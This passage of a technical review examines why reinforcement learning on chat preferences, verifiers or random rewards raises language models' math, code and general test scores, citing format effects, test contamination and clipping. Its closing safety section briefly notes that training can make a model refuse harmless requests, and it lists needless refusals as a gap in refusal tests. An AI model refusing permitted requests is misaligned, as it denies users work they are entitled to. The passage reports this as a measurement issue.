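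Yet the math gain did not depend on having the best reward model. Yin's team repeated the chat run with two smaller reward models from the same Skywork family. The 4B one scored only 80.4% on JudgeBench math, but the model trained with it reached 80.0 on MATH500 and 13.0 on AIME, no worse than with the 8B one. By contrast, Ivison's team and NVIDIA had both seen higher math scores with larger reward models. Perhaps a short run from a base model needs only a roughly accurate reward model. However, all three Skywork models learned from the same preference data, so hidden math content in that data could still explain part of the gain. Repeating the run with a reward model trained without math and science pairs would test this.

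Reward models of this kind also have limits on harder problems. Aggarwal and colleagues trained Qwen3-1.7B on math using the same 8B Skywork model, but got better results with a 32B judge that reasoned before scoring, especially on problems whose answers a rule-based program cannot check. The judge was also four times as large as the Skywork model, and they had trained it on Qwen3-1.7B's own responses, so reasoning may not account for the whole difference.

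Verifiers can fail too. The small verifier that Yin's team used for web questions did badly when Aggarwal's team applied it to problems with complex answers, such as matrices and piecewise functions. Training with it lowered Qwen3-4B-Base's average score from 13.3 to 9.5, while training with a much larger verifier raised it to 31.8. The finding that the type of reward barely affects math scores probably holds only when answers are easy to check.

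The chat prompts contained little math. Yin and colleagues had Gemini 3.8 Flash label each prompt by subject, and 4.4% fell under mathematics and statistics, or about 220 of the 5,000. Technology and computing made up 24.0%, so practice on code could explain part of the code gain. But training on math prompts with a verifier raised HumanEval scores just as much, and those prompts included almost no programming, so practice on code is unlikely to be the main cause.

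### Combining the two rewards

Developers who want both kinds of gain can mix math and chat prompts. Yin's team trained on an even split of the two and got 78.6 on MATH500 and 54.0% on AlpacaEval 2 when the reward model scored everything. The results were 81.0 and 46.5% when the verifier scored the math half instead.

They also applied the two rewards one after the other, which doubled the amount of training. Math with the verifier followed by chat with the reward model gave 83.2 on MATH500 and 14.7 on AIME. The reverse order gave 80.4 and 13.2. This result does not support NVIDIA's early choice to put preferences first, and it differs from NAVER's finding that preference training after verifiable rewards somewhat reduced reasoning ability. But the differences between the two orders are only slightly larger than those between seeds, and Yin's models did not reason at length, as NAVER's and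 NVIDIA's did.

### Format errors and reasoning errors

Yin and colleagues conclude that training improved the model's reasoning. As their first piece of evidence, they divide the wrong answers on MATH500 into format errors and reasoning errors. A format error is a correctly reasoned solution whose final answer the scoring program could not match, and every other wrong answer is a reasoning error.

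| Model | Correct | Format errors | Reasoning errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 71.6% | 1.8% | 26.6% |
| Math, verifier | 79.8% | 0.6% | 19.6% |
| Math, reward model | 78.8% | 0.4% | 20.8% |
| Web, verifier | 77.6% | 0.8% | 21.6% |
| Chat, reward model | 79.2% | 0.8% | 20.0% |

In the chat run, format errors fell from 9 to 4 and reasoning errors fell from 133 to 100, so missing boxes can't be the main cause of the gain. The team checked the remaining format errors by hand.

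The category of reasoning errors is very broad, though, because the team moved all degenerate outputs into it after a small language model had sorted the errors. These outputs included responses that repeated a short string at least nine times, restated the problem or leaked chat template markers. A response that got stuck in a loop would count as a reasoning error even if the working before it was sound.

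The team does not report the number of such responses on MATH500. If there were about 33 among the base model's 500 answers and training fixed them all, that would be enough to explain the whole drop in reasoning errors. This is plausible, because on Arena-Hard's chat prompts, 25.6% of the base model's responses ran to the limit of 4,096 tokens, compared with 1.4% after chat training. The median response on MATH500 stayed near 500 tokens throughout, but a few dozen very long answers would barely affect the median. So the gain could come from more answers finishing, as in NVIDIA's models.

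### More attempts per problem

The second piece of evidence is pass@k. If training only makes existing abilities more reliable, the trained model's lead over the base model should shrink as k grows. The team pooled the 90 problems from the three AIME exams and sampled 32 answers to each.

| Model | k = 1 | k = 8 | k = 32 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 7.7 | 22.3 | 33.3 |
| Chat, reward model | 11.7 | 26.9 | 36.7 |
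| Math, verifier | 14.3 | 28.4 | 38.9 |
| Web, verifier | 12.1 | 29.4 | 42.2 |
| General-Reasoner-4B | 16.1 | 31.7 | 44.4 |

General-Reasoner-4B comes from the same base model, but its developers trained it on 230,000 web questions. The chat run's lead over the base model shrinks only slightly, from 4.0 points with one attempt to 3.4 with 32 attempts. Yin and colleagues take this as a sign of better reasoning.

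However, elicitation could also explain a lead at k = 32. Suppose the base model solves a hard problem in 1% of its attempts and the trained model in 2%. The chance of at least one success in 32 attempts is then 1 − 0.99³² = 28% for the base model and 1 − 0.98³² = 48% for the trained one. Greater reliability alone would produce a 20-point gap on that problem, and the gap would close only after hundreds of attempts.

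The lead is also small. Pass@32 here is the share of problems solved at least once in 32 samples, and the chat run solved 33 of the 90 problems while the base model solved 30. On the 2026 exam alone, the base model solved 11 and the chat run 8, although the chat run did better on a single attempt. Elicitation would produce this pattern, but with only 30 problems it could be chance. The chat run's overall lead at k = 32 comes entirely from the 2024 and 2025 exams, which took place before Alibaba released Qwen3.

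### Most of the math gain comes early

The speed of the math gain is stronger evidence for elicitation. Training on about 1,000 chat prompts instead of 5,000, for a quarter as many iterations, still raised the MATH500 score from 71.6 to 76.4. If the smaller set had the same share of math prompts, it would contain only about 43 of them.

Yin's team also report scores partway through training. The scores after one epoch (one pass through the prompts, or four iterations) come from separate short runs.

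| Epochs | Chat run: MATH500 | HumanEval | AlpacaEval 2 | Math verifier run: MATH500 | HumanEval | AlpacaEval 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 71.6 | 58.5 | 4.3 | 71.6 | 58.5 | 4.3 |
| 1 | 77.2 | 20.1 | 7.9 | 75.6 | 7.3 | 3.0 |
| 5 | 77.0 | 82.3 | 42.4 | 78.4 | 81.1 | 27.2 |
| 10 | 78.8 | 81.1 | 45.1 | 80.8 | 80.5 | 29.7 |
| 15 | 79.2 | 82.3 | 61.2 | 79.8 | 82.9 | 29.9 |

The chat run gained 5.6 of its eventual 7.6 points on MATH500 in the first epoch. By then the model had written about 4,100 responses, roughly 180 of them to math prompts. That is very little practice for learning new mathematics, but it may be enough for a model to start answering questions in a consistent way.

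Math and chat scores also rose at different times, which is evidence against a shared helpfulness direction, because a single internal change should have raised them together. Most of the math gain came while AlpacaEval 2 had barely changed. AlpacaEval 2 then rose by more than 50 points, while MATH500 gained only two.

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) on chat data does not have the same effect. SFT on 5,000 UltraChat conversations lowered the model's MATH500 score from 71.6 to 46.2. Reinforcement learning trains the model on its own responses, so it can strengthen the best of the model's existing behaviours without making it copy another model's.

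### Code scores and weak starting points

The gains in code are larger than those in math and harder to interpret. On Qwen3-8B-Base, chat training raised the HumanEval score from 32.9 to 90.2, and math training with a verifier raised it to 87.2. The 8B model started far below the smaller 4B model from the same family, which scored 58.5, and it also started 3.2 points lower on MATH500. Its low starting scores therefore probably reflect how it answered more than its ability to program.

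The scoring details support this. In many programs, the 8B base model wrote a backslash and the letter n instead of a line break. Yin's team corrected these before scoring, which raised the model's score on MBPP, a set of short Python problems, from 9.8 to 43.1. Other formatting faults may have remained. In the 4B math run, the HumanEval score fell to 7.3 after one epoch and was 81.1 after five. A model is unlikely to forget how to program and relearn it within 20 iterations of math problems, and the team attributes such early scores mostly to how quickly each run learned the response format. They sorted errors by type only for MATH500, so we don't know how much of the code gains came from learning the format.

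A model's starting score can depend heavily on the test setup. On the science test GPQA-Diamond, Yin and colleagues report 43.4 for the untrained Qwen3-4B-Base, while Aggarwal and colleagues report 18.1, which is below the 25 expected from random guessing among four options. After training on math problems with a rule-based verifier, the model gained 26.5 points in Aggarwal's setup and reached 44.6, about the same score that Yin and colleagues report for the untrained model.

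### From math to general tasks

If training mostly teaches a base model to use its abilities reliably, math training should also help outside math. In *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, Huan, Li and colleagues (2025) tested this with 47,000 math problems. They trained one copy of Qwen3-14B-Base by reinforcement learning that rewarded correct answers, and another by SFT on Qwen3-32B's correct solutions, which included long reasoning.

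| Test | Base model | Reinforcement learning | SFT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Math (average of four tests) | 27.7 | 53.8 | 49.8 |
| LiveCodeBench (code) | 29.7 | 40.6 | 21.9 |
| CoQA (conversations about a text) | 10.0 | 28.2 | 1.7 |
| MC-TACO (common sense about time) | 67.7 | 74.0 | 38.2 |
| IFEval (instruction following) | 69.2 | 70.0 | 42.3 |
| HaluEval (spotting invented facts) | 35.7 | 40.7 | 2.3 |

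Reinforcement learning on math raised every score, while SFT on the same problems damaged everything in the table except math. To compare models, the team defined a transferability index. For the last four tests in the table, it is

100 × (average relative gain on those four tests) / (average relative gain on math),

where a relative gain is the change in a score divided by the starting score. The index is 29.3 for reinforcement learning and −41.2 for SFT.

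The positive figure comes mostly from CoQA, where the base model scored only 10.0 and the relative gain was 182%. Without CoQA, the index would be about 5. CoQA's questions are about a given text, so such a low base score suggests that the model was answering in the wrong form. The gain may therefore be the same kind of repair as in the code tests.

Huan and colleagues also calculated the index for publicly available models. All nine SFT models had a negative index on general tasks, while five of the six reinforcement learning models had a positive one. The exception, DAPO-Qwen-32B, scored −6.8. These models differ in their data and starting points as well as their training methods, so the controlled comparison is better evidence.

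Reinforcement learning changed the model's outputs much less than SFT on solutions without long reasoning did. On IFEval prompts, the KL divergence from the base model was 0.019 after reinforcement learning and 0.283 after SFT. The small shift after reinforcement learning fits the idea that the training mainly brought out what the base model could already do.

Unlike these tests, Yin's use a judge to rate open-ended answers. Math training with a verifier raised the 4B model's win rate on Arena-Hard from 26.5% to 64.2%, and the share of responses that hit the token limit fell from 25.6% to 3.2%. If every unfinished response lost before training, and those that now finish win at the new average rate, finishing would account for about 14 of the 38 points gained. The rest must come from other improvements in how the model answers.

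### Models that already know how to chat

A base model can improve a lot by learning to answer and then stop. The scores of a model that has already been through SFT should change less, whether up or down. Yin and colleagues ran four of their configurations on Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, which Meta had already trained as an assistant.

| Prompts | Reward | MATH500 | AIME | HumanEval | AlpacaEval 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
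| None (starting model) | – | 43.6 | 2.8 | 54.9 | 20.8 |
| Math | Verifier | 46.8 | 3.5 | 56.7 | 23.3 |
| Math | Reward model | 47.8 | 3.7 | 56.1 | 29.9 |
| Web | Verifier | 42.6 | 2.2 | 54.3 | 23.0 |
| Chat | Reward model | 47.2 | 2.5 | 56.7 | 35.1 |

Chat training raised MATH500 by 3.6 points, less than half of Qwen's gain and not far above the 2.0-point gap between seeds. HumanEval rose by 1.8 points, or three problems, and AIME did not improve. Math training with a verifier added 2.5 points on AlpacaEval 2, compared with 25.6 points for the Qwen base model. The chat run again matched the math run on MATH500, but both gained much less than they did with Qwen. The two models differ in family and size as well as in prior training, so the comparison cannot isolate the effect of SFT.

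In an earlier study, *Language Models that Think, Chat Better*, Bhaskar, Ye and Chen (2025) first taught Llama-3.1-8B to answer by SFT on about 6,000 responses from Google's Gemini. In one version, each response included a written plan or line of reasoning, and in the other they removed it. They then ran 120 steps of reinforcement learning on chat prompts scored by a reward model, math problems with known answers, or an even mixture of the two. The table gives MATH500 scores.

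| SFT version | After SFT | Chat only | Half chat, half math | Math only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without reasoning | 13.0 | 18.8 | 21.4 | 21.5 |
| With reasoning | 18.8 | 19.4 | 24.0 | 24.7 |

When the SFT data had no written reasoning, chat training raised the score by 5.8 points, about two thirds of the gain from math training. When the data included reasoning, chat training added only 0.6 points, while math training still added 5.9. Including the reasoning had already raised the score after SFT from 13.0 to 18.8, the same 5.8 points that chat training added without it. Chat training may therefore have helped mainly by encouraging the model to work through problems, which the model trained on written reasoning had already learned to do. That would be elicitation of an existing ability, and math training evidently added something more.

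Training these models only on math slightly lowered their chat win rate on AlpacaEval 2, from 26.8% to 25.3% without reasoning and from 29.7% to 28.5% with it. This agrees with the Llama result from Yin's team and suggests that math training produces large chat gains only in base models.

Bhaskar and colleagues trained four starting models, with and without reasoning, using DPO, PPO and GRPO, and MATH500 scores rose above their level after SFT in all 24 cases. In the SimPO study, by contrast, GSM8K scores fell in 29 of 36 cases. One likely reason for the difference is that Bhaskar's DPO runs used a learning rate of 3 × 10⁻⁷, lower than the rate at which SimPO left Llama's math score almost intact.

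Most of what chat training added to Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct was ability that the SFT stage had suppressed. Llama scored 45.2 on MATH500 before any of this training, 28.8 after SFT without reasoning, and 50.6 after GRPO on chat prompts. Qwen scored 74.6, 54.0, and 65.8 at the same stages, so it recovered only part of what it had lost.

A knowledge test in the same study shows elicitation more clearly. When the researchers skipped SFT and applied GRPO directly to the Llama base model, its score on a cleaned-up version of MMLU rose from 36.6 to 55.2. The reward model only scored responses and supplied no text to learn from, so the training can hardly have added that many facts. The base model must already have contained many of the answers but failed to produce them in a usable form.

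Other results don't fit a general improvement in reasoning. Scores on ZebraLogic, a set of logic puzzles, fell in six of the eight GRPO runs that followed SFT. A better judge did not prevent losses either. With Skywork-Reward-V2 in place of its predecessor, the Llama model trained to reason scored higher on chat but got 47.7 instead of 61.7 on the cleaned-up MMLU. Bhaskar and colleagues say they cannot tell how much of the improvement comes from amplifying traits the model already had.

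A control run with an uninformative reward would help separate these possibilities, since random rewards have raised math scores on some Qwen models. Yin and colleagues report no such run, so we can't tell from their Qwen results how much of the math gain required a reward model that prefers better answers, and how much almost any reinforcement learning on the model's own responses would have produced.

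## Random rewards, answer formats and leaked test questions

In 2025, researchers at the University of Washington and the Allen Institute for AI raised a Qwen model's math score by 21 points using random rewards. Other teams have since tried to explain such gains by memorized test questions, previously learned behaviors and the way scoring programs extract answers. Nearly all of their experiments used reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) on math problems, so they apply to chat-preference training only by analogy.

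### Rewards that ignore correctness

In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) trained copies of Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a base model that Alibaba built for math, with GRPO for 300 steps. They used the same math problems for every copy and changed only the reward. Before this training, the model scored 49.4% on MATH500.

| Reward | A response earns 1 point if | Gain on MATH500 |
|---|---|---|
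| Correct answer | it matches the known answer | 29.1 |
| Majority vote | it matches the most common of 64 answers from the untrained model | 27.1 |
| Wrong answer | it matches a label that is known to be wrong | 24.1 |
| Random | a coin flip comes up heads | 21.4 |
| Format | it contains a box with something in it | 13.8 |

The wrong-answer reward still often went to responses with mostly sound reasoning, because the wrong labels were the model's own most common answers. A response also had to contain a readable answer to earn the reward.

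The gain from random rewards is much harder to explain, because the reward carries no information about the response. The score still rose by 15 to 20 points when the team changed the chance of a reward to 70%, 30% or even 0.1%. It didn't change when the chance was zero, because GRPO learns from differences in reward within a group of responses, and with no chance of a reward every response gets the same one.

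Most other models did not benefit. General-purpose Qwen2.5 models improved with the format and wrong-answer rewards, but OLMo-2-7B made substantial gains only with correct answers. Llama 3.1 8B Instruct also improved only with an informative reward, and several uninformative rewards lowered its score. A method that works on Qwen may therefore work because of something specific to Qwen.

### Writing Python without running it

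One such peculiarity is that, before training, Qwen2.5-Math-7B included Python code in 65% of its MATH500 answers. It could not run the code, so it made up the output. Even so, 60.9% of those answers were correct, compared with 28.0% of the answers without code.

After training with random rewards, the share of answers with code reached 95.6%. If accuracy with and without code had stayed the same, this change alone would have raised the score to

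0.956 × 60.9 + 0.044 × 28.0 = 59.5%.

That is a gain of 10 points, about half of what the team observed. The calculation assumes that code helps just as much on the problems the model previously solved in words, which may not be true.

The general-purpose Qwen2.5-7B wrote code in 92.2% of its answers but was right more often without it (61.5% of the time, against 39.9% with code). In the runs that reduced its use of code, about 94% of the gain came from problems on which it stopped using code. Training seems to have moved each model toward whichever of its existing methods worked better.

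The team also encouraged the habit directly. Making Qwen2.5-Math-7B start every answer with "Let's solve this using Python" raised its score from 49.4% to 64.4% without any training. The same opening lowered Llama 3.1 8B Instruct's score from 36.8% to 15.2%.

When responses containing Python received no reward, the format reward stopped helping Qwen2.5-Math-7B, but the wrong-answer reward raised MATH500 scores as much as before. Code is therefore only part of the explanation. Shao and colleagues suggest that training also brings out other useful habits, such as less repetition.

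### How noise can strengthen a habit

GRPO subtracts the group's average reward, so a random reward discourages correct responses as often as it encourages them. The fact that most of the rewarded responses happen to be correct therefore does not explain why random rewards work.

Shao's team instead points to clipping, a safeguard in PPO and GRPO that limits how far one batch of responses can move the model. Let r be a token's current probability divided by its probability when the model wrote the batch. With the usual limit of 0.2, clipping has two effects:

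- If the response had a positive advantage, training stops pushing the token's probability up once r exceeds 1.2.
- If the response had a negative advantage, training stops pushing the probability down once r falls below 0.8.

Under a random reward, upward and downward pushes cancel on average while r is between 0.8 and 1.2. Clipping removes the upward pushes above 1.2 and the downward pushes below 0.8, so it pulls a probability back toward its starting value.

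For a token that is already very likely, that pull works in only one direction. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a token with a probability of 0.85. Its upper limit is 0.85 × 1.2 = 1.02, which no probability can reach. Its lower limit is 0.68, and below that clipping removes the downward pushes but keeps the upward ones, so on average clipping can only raise the token's probability. A token with a probability of 0.5 can reach both of its limits, 0.4 and 0.6, so it has no such advantage. Over many updates, the model would do more of what it already did most of the time.

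When Shao's team switched clipping off, random rewards no longer reliably raised scores. Individual runs were very unstable, though, and some reached high scores by chance.

### Completing half a question

Strengthening a model's most likely answers raises its score only if those answers tend to be right. Wu's team, mainly at Fudan University, suspected that Qwen's most likely answers tended to be right because Qwen had seen the test questions during pretraining. To test this, they gave models the first 60% of each question and counted how often a model wrote the rest word for word.

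| Test | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH500 | 54.6% | 21.2% | 3.8% |
| AIME 2024 | 20.0% | 13.3% | 0.0% |
| AIME 2025 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| LiveMathBench (May 2025) | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

Qwen2.5-Math-7B also gave the correct answer to 53.6% of the truncated MATH500 questions, compared with 2.4% for Llama. On LiveMathBench, which came out after the Qwen2.5 models, the figures were 2% and 1%. This gap is hard to explain unless Qwen had memorized much of MATH500. Wu and colleagues got similar results with Qwen3, the model family that both Yin's team and the Nemotron-Cascade team started from.

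The gains from random rewards fit this pattern. In Spurious Rewards, a random reward raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's AIME 2024 score by 10.2 points. On AIME 2025, whose questions are newer than the model, every reward except the correct-answer one changed the score by −0.4 to 4.5 points. Each exam has only 30 questions, so this comparison is suggestive at best.

For a cleaner test, Wu's team wrote a program that generates arithmetic problems with 1 to 20 steps. The answers often have many decimal places, so a model would almost never earn a reward for an exact match. The team gave partial credit instead. If the model answers a and the correct answer is b, the reward is

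1 − 0.5 · min(|a − b|, 1) − 0.5 · min(|a − b| / (|b| + ε), 1),

where ε is a tiny number that prevents division by zero. An answer of 100.5 when the correct answer is 100 earns about 0.75.

They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on 700 of these problems and tested it on 300 others, once with 5-step problems and once with 10-step ones. Correct rewards steadily improved the model until it beat the best of 16 attempts by the original model. Random rewards made training unstable and produced no reliable gain. Inverted rewards, which favour bad answers, quickly ruined performance.

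Wu and colleagues conclude that contamination is the main reason random rewards help Qwen. They have strong evidence that Qwen memorized the questions, but weaker evidence that memory produced the gain. The generated problems are long calculations with no words, so a habit that helps on competition problems might not help there. Shao's team also found that Qwen2.5-Math-7B stayed accurate when they changed the numbers in familiar questions, which a model that only recalled answers could not do. A more direct test would compare gains on MATH500 questions that the model can complete from memory with gains on those it cannot.

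The truncated questions also show a problem with the starting score. Qwen2.5-Math-7B answered 63.8% of MATH500 correctly when given only the first 80% of each question and no chat template, but it scored only 49.4% on complete questions in Shao's setup, which used the model's official system prompt. Wu's team found that the chat template sharply lowers the scores of Qwen's base models, and they attribute much of the apparent gain from reinforcement learning to the model adapting to the template.

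Chandak, Goel and Prabhu raised a similar objection in a 2025 essay on seven reinforcement learning papers, including *Spurious Rewards*. Most of the papers reported lower scores for the untrained models than the official ones. They argue that a method credited with improving reasoning should at least beat putting a few worked examples in the prompt, which requires no training.

### Disagreement over the cause

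Neither clipping nor contamination is a settled explanation for the gains from random rewards. Chen, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Exploration vs Exploitation*, repeated the random-reward experiment on Qwen2.5-Math-7B and found nearly the opposite of what Shao's team had found. Scores often rose without clipping and sometimes fell with it.

They also calculate that clipping is too weak to matter. It affected at most 0.2% of tokens, and with realistic settings the unclipped part of the update is at least 17 times as large as the correction from clipping. But this comparison ignores direction. Under a random reward, the unclipped part points in a random direction and largely averages out over thousands of responses, while a small bias in a constant direction can add up. The training runs are better evidence against the clipping explanation, though both teams found unclipped runs erratic.

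Chen's team argues against contamination with results from a version of Llama 3.1 8B that DeepSeek had trained to imitate R1's reasoning. With random rewards and no clipping, the model's MATH500 score rose from 65.6% to 76.6% in 100 steps, and training then collapsed at around step 150. But the team also reports that the Llama base model and R1 both show signs of contamination on MATH500, so the result can't rule contamination out. The 8,192-token limit on training responses was also tight for a model that reasons at length, so some of the gain may have come from more answers finishing before they were cut off.

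A better argument is that Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, which may also have seen the test questions, did not make similar gains. The team proposes that random rewards help strong models because those models lose less to mistaken rewards. Suppose a model writes G responses, of which n are correct. With accurate rewards, the correct responses would together receive a total advantage (before dividing by the standard deviation) of

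n(G − n) / G.

With 16 responses, the whole advantage is 4 if 8 are correct and 3 if 12 are. The team proves that the average loss from random rewards is also n(G − n) / G, and treats the smaller loss as a benefit for strong models. But because the loss equals the whole advantage, correct responses get no net reinforcement on average, however strong the model is. The formula helps explain why strong models' scores fluctuate less, but not why they would rise.

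The choice of algorithm also seems to matter. Oertell, Zhan and colleagues found that scores stayed flat under random rewards with two other reinforcement learning methods, RLOO and REBEL. With PPO and GRPO, scores could drift a long way up or down, so a single random-reward run is weak evidence. In a simple choice problem with no language model, GRPO favoured options that were likely from the start, while a plain policy-gradient method did not. This supports Shao's point that the algorithm can strengthen existing habits.

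The effect also appears outside Qwen and math. *Mirage or Method?* (2025) reports that spurious rewards helped a Llama model on two kinds of logic puzzle, though not on the other tasks in the paper.

*Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) traces the gains to particular layers that switch the model from reasoning to recall. However, it labels every question that the model got wrong before training and right afterwards as leaked. This labelling assumes much of the paper's explanation, because better reasoning would also turn wrong answers into right ones.

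Shao and colleagues now emphasize reasoning less than they did at first. In the 2026 version of their abstract, they warn that random rewards can produce large gains on Qwen models that "do not reflect genuine capability improvements".

### The same answer in a different place

A score can also rise when the model gives the same answers but puts them where the scoring program reads them. Lyu (2026), in *Same Answer, New Box*, measured this on four published pairs of 7B models, each a base model and a version trained on math with reinforcement learning. The multiple-choice tests were MMLU, the harder MMLU-Pro, and ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions. All three are outside the training subject, so any gain would look like a spillover.

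On one question about a runner's speed, the base model ended with "The correct answer is B) 5 m/s", and the trained model put the letter B in a box. Both answers were right, but a grading program that reads only boxed answers gave credit only to the trained model.

Lyu stored each model's answers and scored them twice. The first scoring used programs copied from public code. The second used a single program that accepts a clearly stated answer whether or not it is in a box. The share of a gain that comes from format is then

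(gain with the public program − gain with the flexible program) / gain with the public program.

The average gain was 22.5 points with the public scoring programs and 4.0 with the flexible one, so about 82% of the gain came from answer format. When Lyu had language models read a sample of the responses instead, the share was 77%. Format still accounted for most of the gain when the prompt asked for a boxed answer.

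The measured gain depended on which program scored the answers. On the same ARC-Challenge answers from one pair of models, two programs that read only boxes gave a gain of 30.6 points. One that also reads letters in the text gave a gain of 1.0, and one that looks for a line starting with "Answer:" measured a loss of 1.8.

The problem nearly disappeared on GSM8K and MATH500, where about 96% of readable answers from both the base and the trained models were boxed. This agrees with Yin's finding that fixing format errors accounted for a small part of the MATH500 gain. Gains on math may therefore be more reliable than gains on general tests after the same training.

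The 82% figure does not apply to every model. In a 32B pair trained with a different recipe, format accounted for only about 2% of the gain, because the base model already boxed its answers when asked. But chat-preference training also changes how a model words and formats its answers, and many of the earlier studies started from models that had not learned to answer consistently. The large MMLU gain that Bhaskar's team saw after training a Llama base model on chat prompts would be worth rescoring in this way.

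### Formatting features inside the model

*What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (Du, Tang and colleagues, 2026) looked for the same effect in a model's activations. The team used a sparse autoencoder, a small network that breaks activations into "features", only a few of which are active at once. Many features respond to something recognizable, such as a paragraph break.

Two autoencoders trained separately will number their features differently, which makes it hard to follow a feature through training. Du's team solved this with a method they call Fixed-SAE Track, in which they trained one autoencoder on activations from the original model and all its later checkpoints, then froze it and applied it to each checkpoint.

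They mainly studied Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct during 600 steps of GRPO on math. Only about ten features changed substantially, and the largest changes were near the model's output. The features that grew stronger responded to paragraph breaks, new reasoning steps, math delimiters and arithmetic operators. Those that grew weaker responded to things like the objects and units in a problem.

To find out whether these features affected the score, the team added them to the original model's activations while it answered:

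x′ = x + α · (sum of the directions of the strengthened features).

Here x is the activation vector at layer 27 of 28, and α sets the strength of the change, which researchers call steering. The team measured both strict accuracy, which requires a correct answer in the format that training had rewarded, and format-blind accuracy, which accepts a correct answer anywhere.

| Model | Strict accuracy | Format-blind accuracy | Share of answers in the rewarded format |
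|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.050 | 0.275 | 0.092 |
| Original, steered (α = 10) | 0.192 | 0.333 | 0.600 |
| After reinforcement learning | 0.175 | 0.308 | 0.533 |

Steering raised strict accuracy from 0.050 to 0.192, slightly more than reinforcement learning did. Strict accuracy is roughly format-blind accuracy times the share of answers in the rewarded format, and nearly all of the change was in that share. The confidence intervals match a test of 120 problems, so reinforcement learning added 15 correct answers by strict grading but only 4 by format-blind grading, and a gain of 4 could easily be chance.

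"Formatting" is a slightly inaccurate label for what the team added, because the most strengthened feature responds to arithmetic operators. The team steered with the whole set of features, so we can't tell how much of the effect came from layout alone.

Longer training had a larger effect. The team resumed training from the point where scores had levelled off and ran another 2,000 steps at a constant learning rate. Format-blind accuracy rose from 0.300 to 0.408, while the share of answers in the rewarded format rose from 0.108 to 0.983. If this test also had 120 problems, the format-blind gain is 13 problems, or a little under two standard errors. This is probably a real improvement in reasoning, but I would want to see it on a larger test.

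Much of that improvement could still come from eliciting abilities the model already had. The team took 29 GSM8K problems that a related model, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, solved only after reinforcement learning. Given 64 attempts at each problem, the model solved all 29 at least once without that training. In another comparison, a few worked examples in the prompt raised a base model's GSM8K score from 39.6% to 74.8%, almost the 76.0% it reached through reinforcement learning. On the harder MATH500, the examples raised the score only about a third as much as reinforcement learning did.

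### Borrowing a few tokens

Formatting explains much less of the gain on competition problems. In *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-4B-Base on math with GRPO and tested it on the 120 AIME problems from 2022 to 2025. Its score rose from 10.0% to 19.3%. About 12% of the base model's ordinary responses had no final answer. If all of those had finished and been as accurate as the rest, the base model's score would have risen only to about 11.4%.

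To find out where the gain came from, the team generated each answer with the base model and ran the trained model on the same text. Wherever the two models had different most likely next tokens, the team used the trained model's token. This happened at about 4% of positions and raised the base model's score to 18.4%, recovering 90.5% of the gain.

| How the base model writes its answer | AIME score | Share of the gain recovered |
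|---|---|---|
| On its own | 10.0% | 0% |
| Starts with "Alright" | 13.2% | 35% |
| Starts with "Alright", then uses its own top choice at disagreements | 14.7% | 51% |
| Uses the trained model's choice at disagreements | 18.4% | 90.5% |

The first borrowed token was always "Alright", the trained model's usual opening. Forcing the base model to start with that word, without borrowing any other tokens, recovered about a third of the gain. Such an opening might work by triggering a style of reasoning that the model can already produce, much as the Python opening did for Qwen2.5-Math-7B.

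The later choices contributed more, and the team could not replace them with simple rules for inserting words such as "Wait". Four percent of an average 6,217-token response is about 250 tokens, which is more than the phrase "a few decisions" in the study's title suggests. The trained model had to choose each one in context, so the method locates the useful changes but doesn't show that they are simple, and some may well involve new reasoning.

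With 256 attempts per problem, the combined models solved 67.5% of problems, compared with 61.4% for the trained model alone. Borrowing a few tokens seems to have kept more of the base model's variety. The result would be hard to explain if the trained model's advantage came mainly from solutions the base model couldn't find.

Du's and Zhang's teams both studied reinforcement learning on math, so neither result shows how chat-preference training raises math scores. Chat training could work the same way if reward models favour clear steps and tidy endings. Repeating Zhang's experiment with a model trained only on chat preferences could test this. If a single opening word recovered most of that model's math gain, elicitation would be the likely cause.

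### Test questions in preference data

Preference data can also contain leaked test questions. UltraFeedback, which was used for many of the results in earlier sections, originally included questions from TruthfulQA. A preference pair that ranks a true answer above a popular misconception trains the model on almost exactly what the multiple-choice version of TruthfulQA measures.

Ivison's team removed the TruthfulQA questions from their training data, so direct leakage cannot explain their 12.7-point truthfulness gain, although the remaining data might contain similar questions. In studies that left the TruthfulQA questions in, a higher score on that test cannot be treated as a spillover.

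GSM8K's public training questions are easier to overlook, because someone who builds a preference dataset by combining older collections can include them without noticing. A higher GSM8K score then comes from targeted training, as in Tülu 3's RLVR stage, even if no test questions leaked. Calling the data "general" doesn't rule this out.

A filter that looks for shared runs of words can miss reworded test questions. Cleaning the preference data also doesn't erase test questions the model memorized in pretraining, and later training can make the model more likely to recall them.

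### Controls that separate these effects

Four controls would separate most of these explanations.

| Control | What it isolates | Precaution |
|---|---|---|
| Random reward, with the same prompts, algorithm and number of steps | Gains that need no information about answer quality | Use several seeds and choose the stopping point in advance |
| Fresh problems, written after the model's pretraining | Memorized questions and answers | Match the style and difficulty of the old test |
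| Format-blind grading of the same stored answers | Changes in where or how the model states its answer | Check that the program can read both models' answers equally often, and count unfinished answers separately |
| A second model family | Habits or leaks peculiar to one family | Choose a model that is about as good at the task to begin with |

The precaution about stopping points matters because scores can drift widely under random rewards, so anyone who picks the best checkpoint from such a run will usually find a gain. The equivalent control for DPO is to shuffle the labels so that the chosen answer is the better one in only half the pairs.

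Yin's team used some form of every control except the random reward. Chat training raised their 4B model's MATH500 score by 7.6 points, but only the gain beyond what random rewards would have produced can be attributed to the reward model's preferences.

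## How general preference data changes safety scores

Safety scores are harder to interpret than math scores because "safety" covers several behaviours. After the same training, a model might refuse more harmful requests and more harmless ones, and still write insulting text when a prompt leads toward it. Each behaviour has its own tests, and training on a preference dataset can raise the score on one while lowering it on another.

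### What safety tests measure

| Behaviour | Example of a test | What the score leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Refusing harmful requests | AdvBench, a list of harmful instructions | Needless refusals |
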